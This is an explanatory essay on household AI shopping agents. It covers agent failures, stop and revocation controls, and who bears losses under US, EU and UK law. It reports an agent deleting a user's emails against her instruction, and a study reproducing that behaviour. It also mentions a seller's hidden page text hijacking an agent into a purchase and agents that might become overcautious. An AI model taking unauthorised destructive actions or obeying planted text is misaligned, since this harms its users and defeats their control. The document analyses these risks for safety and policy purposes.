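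Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. She had tried the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary had left out her instruction.

That explanation is plausible but not settled. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and that she wrote she might have missed one. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. But she had just repeated the rule in her question, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the model's context when it deleted the emails. TechCrunch could not independently verify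 the incident, according to its article *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*.

An experiment modelled on the case supports her explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent the same kind of task and told it not to act without permission. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of those, and in the other two the summary kept the rule but the agent broke it.

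Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem, but the agent sometimes disobeyed a rule it had just received. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Why a written instruction is not an enforced limit

A rule in a conversation is part of the text the model uses to choose its next step, so it influences that step, but nothing checks the step against the rule. The model may not receive the rule, may misread it, or may give more weight to finishing the task. But a card issuer's $25 limit applies regardless of what the model concludes.

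Better summaries help with only part of this. In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that the summarising methods kept 17% of users' constraints on average. Wording a rule more strictly helped somewhat. They then had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of rules, which the software attached to each summary. With this list, over 90% of the rules survived. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. A household agent that broke "ask before buying" in one case out of twenty would still need a spending limit on the card.

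OpenClaw's security documentation likewise describes guardrails in the system prompt as "soft guidance only" and assigns enforcement to settings outside the model, such as restrictions on which tools the agent can use. By default, on a computer with one trusted user, the agent runs commands without asking for approval. The owner can instead require approval for every command, permit only listed commands, or block all commands. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a read-only mode that removes the editing tools.

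If Yue's agent had been able to read emails but not delete them, losing her instruction would have done much less harm. The homeowner could let the agent fill a basket without giving it any means to check out. After the deletions, OpenClaw saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting, but that rule is text, like the instruction it lost.

A typed "stop" has the same weakness, and it may also take effect late. Under the default setting in OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a new message waits until the agent has finished its current actions, and the model then reads it before deciding what to do next. Under another setting, the message waits until the whole run ends. A third, "interrupt", aborts the run at once. Yue's posts don't establish which setting her agent used. If an agent had already sent an order to a shop when its owner typed "stop", the default setting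 would not call the order back.

### What a working stop has to reach

Stopping one conversation doesn't necessarily stop everything it started. OpenClaw's interrupt setting aborts only the session that receives the message. Sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task) and scheduled jobs run separately, and scheduled jobs can continue after the original chat has ended. In Anthropic's Claude Code, one keyboard shortcut cancels the main agent's current work and another stops the sub-agents in the background.

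Suppose the homeowner tells the agent to stop buying parts. The main agent complies, but a sub-agent is still comparing water filters, and a weekly task will photograph the shelf again on Monday. The shop has a saved card. The printer has already received a file and will finish printing it even if the homeowner switches off the computer that sent it.

Revocation, the withdrawal of an agent's authority, works only if every system that relies on the authority learns of it. Donald Kossmann of the payments company Chargebacks911 argues in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that companies should be able to pause or revoke an agent's authority immediately. A household would need to do the following, roughly in this order:

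1. Block the agent's card or payment token. This works even if the owner doesn't know how many programs are using it.
2. Shut down the agent, its sub-agents and its scheduled jobs, using a control that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.
3. Withdraw shop logins and unused mandates from every company that accepts them.
4. Cancel each order, repair visit and print job that the agent has already handed over.
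5. Check that the old access no longer works.

The fourth step is easy to forget because blocking a card feels final, but the seller may still ship the bracket if the card issuer has already authorised the payment. The last step has a precedent in OpenClaw's checklist for changing the password to its control program, which ends by confirming that the old password no longer works.

The owner also needs to be able to do all this remotely. Yue could run to her Mac mini, but the homeowner may be on another continent. A stop button in the card issuer's app would protect the household's money better than one in the agent's chat window. Mandates that expire within an hour would also help, because a company that missed the revocation would soon reject the agent's orders anyway.

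Finally, the owner needs a record of what the agent did. Jenkins and colleagues note that a supervisor may see only the final output when the error happened earlier, in a delegated subtask or another company's service. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that, after Yue's incident, the researcher Kate Crawford called for an end-to-end audit of agents' actions, mainly to establish responsibility. The homeowner could use the same record to find which orders to cancel.

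### What a return tells the agent

When the owner returns the bracket, the agent learns that something was wrong with the purchase but not what, and each possible reason calls for a different correction.

| Why the owner returned it | What the agent should change | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| It was the wrong part | The part number it has for this refrigerator | The permission to replace worn brackets |
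| It cost too much | The price limit or the choice of seller | The diagnosis and the part number |
| The old one was fine | The evidence it requires before ordering | The part number and the price limit |

An agent that wrongly guesses why the owner rejected a part can make matters worse. If the shelf only needed a screw tightened but the agent concludes that it ordered the wrong bracket, it will order a different one that the owner doesn't need either. If it concludes that the owner never wants brackets, it won't order a replacement when one breaks. Until it knows the reason, the agent should stop ordering that part and ask the owner, "Wrong part, too expensive, or not needed?", which takes a few seconds to answer. The seller's return form is less reliable because a buyer may tick whichever reason gives free postage.

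Returns also reveal only some mistakes. Sending the bracket back recovers $9.40 after postage, and many owners would rather leave it in a drawer. An agent that learned only from returns would count the unreturned bracket as a success, just as it might count an unread notice as approval. It would also learn slowly, since a household may return only one or two parts a year.

The information an agent stores after a return can go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises tests in which agents whose memory only added entries did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Deleting the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. If the owner replaces the refrigerator, the agent should delete the old bracket's part number rather than keep it alongside the new one.

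The same review describes a problem called authority collapse, in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the restrictions on how the agent may use it. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. For example, the owner might return a cheap copy with the comment "I'd have preferred the original", and the agent might later store this as a standing instruction to "buy original brackets". In the tests, labelling each memory with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The bracket entry could carry the label "preference only, does not permit a purchase", which the ordering program could check before placing an order.

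## Who is bound by an agent's purchase and who pays for its mistakes

When an agent orders the wrong bracket, contract law determines whether the owner owes the seller for it, and payment law determines whether the bank must refund the owner. A bank may therefore refund a card payment while the owner still has a valid contract with the seller, or refuse a refund even though the seller had no right to the money.

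Most of the relevant rules predate language models. *The Next AI Frontier*, the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's overview of purchases by agents, notes that courts have yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Lawyers can therefore only predict how a court would rule on the bracket.

### When an automated order binds the owner

In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Its section 14 recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents", meaning programs that people use to start or answer transactions without reviewing each one. Under the version enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*, such a contract can form "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did.

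Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat the acts of a person's software as acts of that person. One example in the comments is a computer programmed to order goods when stock information meets certain conditions, which is close to an instruction to replace parts when they wear out. According to the comments, the buyer's intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. An owner therefore can't avoid the contract on the ground that they were asleep when the agent placed the order.

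With a language model, however, one party programs the agent and another uses it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, another law firm's analysis, describes a hypothetical developer that programs its agent to favour a partner's shop even when the shop is poor value. Proskauer doubts that a small conflict of this kind would move liability from the user to the developer, but thinks a larger one might raise harder questions. The federal E-SIGN Act, which a New York court might apply, leaves more room for argument, because it recognises an electronic agent's contract only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, but does not define when it is.

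The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, gives a similar answer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template adopted in 2024 that countries can enact. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the bracket example, these facts mostly point to the owner. An unexpected result does not by itself change the attribution, although the owner may have a claim against the agent's provider under other law.

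### Whether the error rules help

Section 10(2) of UETA lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose the owner places an order personally, without an agent, and types 10 instead of 1 into an automated checkout that has no confirmation screen. The owner can avoid the order by promptly telling the seller about the mistake, following reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not using or benefiting from them.

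The same rule does not help if the owner's agent orders 10 brackets. It covers an individual's error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, and the official comments classify an electronic agent's own error as a "system error" outside the rule. The rule also requires the owner to notify the other person and return the goods to them, which makes sense only if that person is the seller. This counts against an argument that the other person is OpenAI when an owner gives a mistaken instruction to a hosted agent such as ChatGPT.

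Section 10(1) is a little more promising. If buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, the one that did can avoid an erroneous order that the procedure would have caught. For example, a shop might agree to check each part number against the customer's refrigerator model. If the shop skipped the check, an owner who had followed the procedure could perhaps cancel the order.

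However, section 10 covers only changes and errors in transmission. The comments give the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose computer changes the number to 1,000. An agent that turned "one bracket" into "ten brackets" might fit that example, but if an agent chose the wrong bracket and ordered it as intended, there was no error in transmission. Proskauer suggests that section 10 may be relevant to misread prompts and to hallucinations, in which a model invents something, but this seems optimistic when the error is in the agent's choice.

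Other cases fall under the general law of mistake. Broadly, when only the buyer was mistaken, the buyer can avoid the contract if the seller had reason to know of the mistake and the buyer did not bear the risk of it. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. A seller might well question an order that large, but would have no reason to question an order for a single bracket.

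Under UNCITRAL's Article 8, which countries may leave out, the seller cannot rely on an automated order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders, as well as unexpected orders from a system that is working properly. UETA's rule for individuals is narrower because it requires a human error, but it does not depend on what the seller knew. Neither rule would release the buyer from an ordinary-looking order for one wrong bracket.

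### Debit cards, credit cards and authority

Separate US statutes protect debit and credit card users. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cap what a consumer can lose to unauthorised debit card transactions and other unauthorised transfers from a bank account.

| Type of payment | Most the consumer can lose to unauthorised use |
|---|---|
| Debit card, reported within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
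| Debit card, reported later but within 60 days of the bank statement | $500 |
| Debit card, not reported within those 60 days | No cap on later transfers that a timely report would have prevented |
| Credit card | $50, or the amount charged before the issuer was told, if that is less |

In both cases, the bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for retail banks. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a bank must have made certain disclosures to hold a debit customer liable for even the capped amounts.

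The definition of "unauthorised" is the difficulty for the homeowner. Under Regulation E (eCFR, the official online collection of federal rules), a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device". *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, interprets this term to include cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer. Under the CFPB's commentary (2016), a consumer who lends a card to a relative or colleague bears the whole loss if that person spends more than agreed, except for transfers made after the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer use the account.

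If the law treats the household's agent like that colleague, a $25 spending limit given only to the agent does not protect the owner against the bank. Telling the agent to stop does not protect the owner either, because the bank has to receive the notice.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's client alert, calls this allocation of risk "largely settled" and applies it to both human and AI helpers. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure, and asks whether a consumer who lets an agent start transactions has "provided" an access device at all. Regulation E uses the word "person", and software is not a person. A bank could reply that the owner gave the card to the company behind the agent, or that the agent is only the owner's tool, so the owner made the transfer. The owner has a better argument if a wallet withheld the card details from the agent until an approval was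 given. An order that bypassed the approval would then lack actual authority, and the agent would never have held the card.

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z ask whether the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority:

- Actual authority comes from what the owner told the agent, such as "buy bracket DB-2047 for up to $25".
- Implied authority covers what the agent needs to decide to carry out that instruction, such as choosing standard delivery.
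- Apparent authority comes from what the owner's conduct leads others reasonably to believe. If the agent has bought filters from a shop for a year with the owner's saved card, the shop may reasonably assume that it can buy a bracket too, whatever the owner has told it in private.

Apparent authority could therefore bind an owner to an order they had expressly forbidden. Goodwin thinks the test "arguably covers" an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls its application to AI agents "at best, unclear".

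Whether the cardholder benefited matters for both credit and debit cards. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case about a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. Because he had benefited, he could not claim that charges on it were unauthorised, even if a third person had made them. An owner who fits the disputed bracket would have the same problem. The white paper reverses this point for debit cards, listing a benefit as something that helps the consumer.

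### How a chargeback moves the loss

A bank that refunds a customer often recovers the money. The card networks promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions, subject to conditions, which protects them more than the statutory caps do. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the card issuer pays first and can then use a chargeback to pass the loss to the merchant's bank and ultimately to the merchant. The merchant avoids the loss by producing sufficient evidence that the customer authorised and authenticated the payment, which is one reason merchants may want signed mandates.

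Regulation Z also lets a credit-card customer dispute a purchase they authorised if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. Goodwin expects some consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice to claim one of these failures. The merchant usually bears the cost, and a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its ability to take cards.

PayPal tells sellers that its Seller Protection programme will judge claims about agents' purchases by its usual criteria, including proof of delivery and prompt replies. That gives an honest seller some reassurance, but proof that the bracket arrived does not show whether the owner wanted it.

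These protections depend on the payment method. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose cheaper payment methods outside the card networks, such as stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money), where chargebacks and perhaps the federal rules may not apply. An owner whose agent saved 30 cents in fees this way could lose the chance of a refund.

### Three mistaken orders under US law

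Suppose the owner uses an ordinary saved card and the seller is honest except where stated. Under the same seller's terms as before, returning a $20.40 order costs the owner $11 in delivery and postage.

| Mistake | Contract with the seller | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a part for the wrong refrigerator | Probably binding | Probably authorised | Probably authorised, but the owner may dispute a part they refuse |
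| The agent orders the right bracket after the owner has fixed the shelf | Binding | Authorised | Authorised, with the same possible dispute |
| A hijacked agent buys a $190 compressor relay | Not enforceable by a seller who arranged the fraud | Disputed | Disputed |

In the first case, the owner's claim against the seller depends on what caused the error. If the agent ordered the correct part and the seller packed another, the seller broke the contract and owes a remedy. The owner also has a good claim if the listing wrongly said the part would fit. But if the agent misread an accurate listing, the seller did nothing wrong, and the owner will normally lose at least the $11. A credit-card dispute might shift the loss to the seller, but the seller could answer that it delivered what the agent ordered.

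The second case is the bracket from the earlier example, which arrived after the owner had levelled the shelf by tightening a screw. The owner had authorised the agent to buy that part at that price, so the owner bears the loss. The owner could try an argument from Goodwin, who discusses an agent that books a flight connection too short to be usable. The booking matches every stated preference, but the user could claim that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Similarly, the owner could claim that permission to replace the worn bracket lapsed once the shelf was level. That argument might support a claim against the agent's provider, but it is weak against a seller who could not see the shelf.

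The dispute would be harder to decide if the owner had asked the agent only to search, as Fowler did with the eggs, because the agent would have had no actual authority to buy. Under Goodwin's reading of Regulation E, a debit-card customer would still bear the loss, because the agent held the card. A credit-card customer's liability would depend on whether the agent had apparent authority.

In the third case, a dishonest seller hides text on its product page that makes the agent buy the relay. The owner could resist the contract because of the fraud, and Article 8 would also block a seller who knew that the owner did not expect the order. An honest seller would be in a stronger position. If an attacker made the agent buy the relay from an honest seller and have it sent to the attacker's address, the seller might have no reason to suspect anything.

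The bank's position is harder to predict. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. This covers an attacker who steals the card number, but one who only misleads the agent never obtains the card. On Goodwin's broad view, owners who hand over credentials are responsible for what follows, with exceptions such as prior notice to the bank, so the owner loses $190. If the transfer counts as unauthorised and the owner reports it promptly, the law limits the loss to $50. The Consumer Bankers Association leaves the question open for both kinds of card.

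Kiplinger, a personal finance publication, reports advice to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance. This caps the loss whichever lawyers are right about who is liable.

### Withdrawal and payment rights in the EU and UK

A European owner could undo the second order without proving that anyone made a mistake. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive normally gives consumers 14 days after delivery to cancel an online purchase from a business without giving a reason. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 provide the same period. US law has no general equivalent for online shopping, so an American owner depends on the seller's returns policy.

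If the bracket arrives on 9 December, the European owner has until 23 December to withdraw from the purchase, which leaves eight days after the trip. The seller must refund the price and standard delivery, but the owner usually pays the return postage. The mistake therefore costs the owner $6 instead of $11.

The right does not cover goods made to the consumer's specifications, so an owner whose agent sends a custom design to a print service probably can't return the result. It excludes urgent repair visits that the consumer specifically requested, which could include an emergency plumber's. It also doesn't cover a second-hand bracket bought from a private seller.

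European law also regulates what a buyer sees before ordering. On 10 January 2019, the Higher Regional Court in Munich ruled against Amazon in a case that a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia had brought over its Dash Button. Customers chose a product when they set up the button, but Amazon's terms let it change the price or send a substitute, so someone who pressed the button might not know what they were buying or for how much. The court held that Amazon had to give the price and product information immediately before the order, and that the button lacked the required wording about an obligation to pay. Amazon stopped selling the buttons later that winter.

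A household's own agent is a different case, because the seller may show the price and a correctly labelled order button on its website, where the agent reads them and the owner doesn't. The Munich ruling is a clearer warning for a manufacturer whose appliance reorders from the manufacturer's own shop at that day's price. The court had no reason to decide whether information shown to a customer's software has reached the customer. US lawyers face a similar question. At a Consumer Bankers Association symposium, some participants thought agents might read dense disclosures better than people do, while others feared that consumers would never see them.

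European payment rules are also designed for approval by a person. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. For most online payments, the bank must check two independent factors, such as the customer's phone and fingerprint, and link the approval to the amount and the payee. The UK has similar rules. An agent can't complete a fingerprint check, so either the owner must approve the payment or an exemption must apply, such as the EU's for some payments of up to €30.

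The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to €50 in the EU, or £35 in the UK, when someone misuses a lost or stolen card, and the whole loss if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Neither the EU nor the UK has a direct counterpart to the US exception for an access device that the consumer handed over. However, customers must keep their credentials safe, and a bank could argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent. Laurence Booth of the UK payments company Trust Payments says that existing UK rules "largely assume that a person is making and authorising the purchase", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

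On the contract side, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate UNCITRAL's model law or issue non-binding guidance.

### American Express's promised cover

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. It called the commitment, Amex Agent Purchase Protection, an industry first. The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) are fairly demanding:

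- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and connected to its developer kit.
- American Express must receive from the agent a record of the purchase that the cardholder approved.
- The purchase must deviate from that record.
- The cardholder must first try to return the item, where a return is possible.

The cover would include the full transaction and other reasonable charges the error directly caused. Claims may fail where the instruction used subjective terms, such as "best" or "really nice". The company can change the terms of the cover at any time.

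The cover looks useful for the first mistaken order. If the approved record named part DB-2047 and the agent bought another part, the deviation would be easy to prove, and the owner might also recover the $11 return cost. The cover would not help with the second order, because that order matched the record exactly. An instruction such as "Replace parts when they wear out" might not qualify on its own, since people can disagree about what counts as worn.

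According to Mușat (2026), in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*, American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud, not agent error. The company also says it would protect merchants from chargebacks when the agent made the error within an authenticated transaction. It would presumably absorb such losses or recover them from the agent's developer, but its published conditions don't specify which.

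In October 2026, nobody could yet rely on American Express's promise of protection against incorrect AI purchases. ABC Money reports that Intent Intelligence, the system for recording what the customer approved, had no live integrations and that American Express had not yet published the full terms. Kiplinger nevertheless describes American Express as the only credit-card provider currently offering such protection.

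### Who should bear the loss

The case for leaving the loss with the owner is that the owner chose to delegate and benefits from the time saved. Only the owner knew about the tightened screw and could have told the agent. If someone else paid for every regretted purchase, owners would have less reason to set narrow limits. This argument fits the second mistaken order well but is weaker for the first, where the owner gave a precise instruction and had no way to inspect or repair the model that misread it.

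One argument for making the developer pay for an agent's mistakes is that the developer can fix the agent. Shimizu and colleagues found that a cheap second model stopped all purchases based on weak evidence in their tests, and a developer that paid for mistakes would have a reason to add such a check. The argument is stronger if the developer earns money by steering users to certain shops. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that a human agent with divided loyalties must generally disclose them and obtain the client's consent.

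At present, developers can often use contract terms to avoid paying for an agent's mistakes. Proskauer found that the terms of early agent products disclaimed responsibility for the agents' actions and asked users to cover claims arising from the agents' use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, but arbitration clauses and legal costs make small claims impractical. Product liability law is also poorly suited to these cases because it mainly compensates injuries, not the expense of an unwanted part. A developer can also argue that it warned users. Andrew Lee of Tasklet, for example, told CBS News that his company does not yet recommend its agents for shopping.

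Sellers can prevent some errors, because they write the listings and can ask for the refrigerator's model number. They can also resell a returned bracket. But a seller can't know whether a shelf still sags. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk to an agent platform by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. If sellers had to pay for every agent's misjudgement, more of them would probably block agents.

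Banks can spread losses over millions of customers, and the 1978 Act is a precedent for asking them to. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the Act's limits on liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. A bank is a sensible party to bear the loss from a hijacked agent, since it already monitors for fraud. It is less able to prevent the purchase of a wrong part, because it usually sees the price and payee but not the part number. Goodwin points out that banks can limit their exposure by forbidding customers to use their cards with agents, though this would protect customers mainly by denying them the service.

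Dividing losses by cause seems fairer than making one party pay for all of them. The developer would pay when its agent departs from a clear instruction, the seller when the listing is wrong, the bank when an outsider takes control, and the user when the agent follows an instruction that turns out badly. But someone would have to establish what the user said and why the agent acted, and for an $11 loss that investigation would cost more than the refund.

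Automatic cover would avoid most of that expense. If one order in 50 went wrong and each mistake cost $11 to undo, a provider could refund them all for an average of 22 cents an order. The provider would need some protection against abuse, such as American Express's requirement that customers try to return the item first. Automatic cover would be harder to arrange for a free, open-source agent that the owner runs at home, because no company collects a fee that could pay for refunds.

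## Rules proposed to limit what agents may do

A bill before the US Senate would give a homeowner's agent the right to shop on the largest websites and require the agent to act in the owner's interest, but it would not settle who pays for an unwanted part. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer (AI AGENT) Act.

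The stated purpose of S. 5051 is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. Since 2019, Warner has also proposed a related bill that would let social media users appoint an outside service to manage their privacy and account settings (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This background may explain why S. 5051 covers access to platforms in detail and mistakes only briefly.

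The Congressional Record (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and somebody would have to introduce it again.

The clauses discussed here come from the discussion draft of 29 June, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The official record of the introduced bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists the same length, 25 pages, and cites the same federal statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced version matches the draft on every main provision, although the wording may differ in places.

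### Which agents and shops the bill covers

The draft applies to a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. An agent that fails any of these four conditions falls outside the definition, so the draft gives it no right of access and imposes none of the duties on it.

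The bill could leave out the agents that most need limits. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address an agent that takes over the user's browser and acts as the user. It assumes that agents will use a separate interface built for them. A homeowner who gives an agent the password to a shop account has not documented or limited what the agent may do, so the draft's protections may not apply.

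The bill defines a platform as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The definition covers retailers as well as social media, banking and AI services. Amazon and Walmart would very probably qualify, but an appliance manufacturer's own online shop probably would not. The manufacturer could therefore keep blocking the agent, even if no one else sold the right bracket. The bill also would not affect parts printed at home.

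The duties may cover more shops than the right of access does. Once an agent counts as custodial because it can use one large platform, the draft regulates how it handles the user's "electronic commerce decisions", with no mention of the size of the shop. An agent registered to use Walmart would arguably owe the owner the same loyalty when it bought from the manufacturer.

### Setting limits and withdrawing them

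The draft would require a limited scope but does not define one. It would not set a spending limit or require an agent to ask before each purchase. An instruction such as "Replace parts when they wear out" excludes buying a new television, but it doesn't fix a price, a seller or a list of parts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could write special terms for particular commercial settings, including how much authority a user may delegate there.

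The FTC would then have to choose between requiring confirmation of each order and letting users set their own limits. Confirmation produces clearer evidence of consent and gives the owner a chance to mention something the agent may not know about, such as a screw they have already tightened. But people approve requests less carefully as the number grows, so requiring confirmation for every water filter would probably make them less careful about approving a $400 compressor.

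Singapore's approach is a reasonable middle course. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to restrict an agent's access and autonomy in advance and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. For household purchases, this would mean that an agent needs the user's confirmation for a final sale but can buy a returnable bracket within a limit the user has set. This would fit what the annotators in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment wanted, since they agreed most about final sales. Legislators would still have to define "irreversible", and sellers would have an incentive to call a sale returnable while making returns difficult.

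The draft is more specific about withdrawal. It would require the FTC, within 180 days of enactment, to make rules that give users an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and require the platform to be told promptly. That would fix one of the failures listed earlier, in which a shop never learns that the owner has told the agent to stop.

But the clause on the platform's response provides only that it "may" deny access to an agent whose user has revoked consent. The FTC could make denial mandatory in its rules. The mechanism also covers only the platform, so the owner would need to notify the card issuer, the print service and the printer separately, and an order already on its way would still arrive.

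### A duty of loyalty

An agent with access to someone's email, shop accounts and credit cards should behave much as a fiduciary does, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026). A fiduciary is a person, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first. The draft would forbid an agent to handle a user's purchases in any way that:

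- benefits the agent to the user's detriment
- results in reasonably foreseeable harm to the user
- is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations

Under the proposed rules, an agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not use the owner's data for advertising or profiling, or pass its authority to another company's agent without the owner's specific permission.

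Suppose the manufacturer sells the bracket for $14, and another shop sells the identical part for $18 and pays the agent's provider a 10% commission. If the agent buys from the second shop, the provider earns $1.80 and the owner pays $4 more. Under ordinary consumer law, the FTC could act if the provider had hidden the commission or promised to find the lowest price. If the provider had clearly disclosed the commission and made no such promise, its case would be much weaker. The duty of loyalty would forbid the purchase either way, because no contract, terms of service or consent from the user could waive it.

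Commissions would remain legal where they did no harm. If both shops charged $14, the agent could choose the one that paid it. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), an explanation of the June draft, accepts affiliate links if the agent doesn't put the consumer's interests below its own. The draft's wording needs some repair because it prohibits benefits to "the custodial user agent", which is software, whereas the $1.80 goes to the company behind it. A court would probably read the clause to include the company, but the drafters could remove the doubt with a few words.

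The UK has relied on ordinary consumer law. In guidance published in March 2026, its Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that existing law applies when they use AI agents with customers, and that they are as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does. This approach has the advantage of already being in force. It works well against a shop whose agent misleads a buyer about the return policy, but is less suited to the case of the $18 bracket, where nobody has told the owner anything false.

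The argument for loyalty is strongest where the user can't see what the agent rejected. An owner who receives an $18 bracket sees a reasonable price and a part that fits. To discover that the agent rejected a cheaper bracket, they would have to repeat the search they used the agent to avoid.

A duty that users cannot waive takes some choices away from them. An owner might accept advertising in exchange for a free agent, but the draft would bar the provider from using the owner's data to target the ads. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, which some households could not afford. According to the section-by-section explanation, the draft would still allow advertising based only on the current search.

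The ban on foreseeable harm could also make agents overcautious. The draft joins its three prohibitions with "or", so following the owner's directions does not excuse a foreseeable loss. Suppose an owner says, "Buy the $6 bracket from the clearance page. It might not fit and they won't take it back, but I'll risk it." The owner has clearly consented and the foreseeable loss is small, but a nervous provider might still have its agent refuse. An exception for informed instructions about the owner's own money would solve this without permitting self-dealing.

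### What the agent would have to record

A custodial agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. A homeowner returning from a trip could then see what the agent ordered, from whom and when, and would know enough to start cancelling orders.

The draft requires a record of the agent's actions but not of its reasons. The record would show an order for a bracket on 6 December but need not include the photograph of 29 November that led to it. If the owner wanted to argue that the agent had relied on old evidence, the most useful document might not exist. The draft also sets no minimum period for keeping records and lets users have them deleted, so someone who chose automatic deletion for privacy could lose evidence they later need.

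The larger omission is the one in Luitel's example of the unwanted shirt, where nothing connected the different companies' records. Of the five measures he lists, the bill would supply about half:

| Luitel's measure | What the June draft contains |
|---|---|
| A verifiable link between user, agent and task | Standards for verifying the agent and the user's delegation, but no requirement to identify the task |
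| Limits specific to the task | Credentials of limited scope, which need not be as narrow as one task |
| A link between all the companies' records | Nothing |
| A check before each action | A check that the request for access is genuine, but none on each purchase |
| Records that reveal later alteration | Standards for "auditable" records, which might include this |

Requiring the agent, the shop and the card issuer to store a shared order identifier would fill the third row fairly cheaply. But it would also weaken privacy by making it easier to assemble a complete history of what a household buys.

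### Registration and certification

Every provider of a custodial agent would have to register with the FTC before its agent used a platform's interface. According to the section-by-section explanation, this is meant to guard against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app through which Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or its agent breached their duties.

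The FTC could allow providers to register by attesting to their own compliance, so a registered agent might not have been tested by anyone. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires a provider to register before its agent gains access but does not clearly require the evaluation to come first, so an agent might shop for almost six months before anyone evaluated its registration. If the FTC made providers wait for the evaluation, a small company could have no product to sell during those months.

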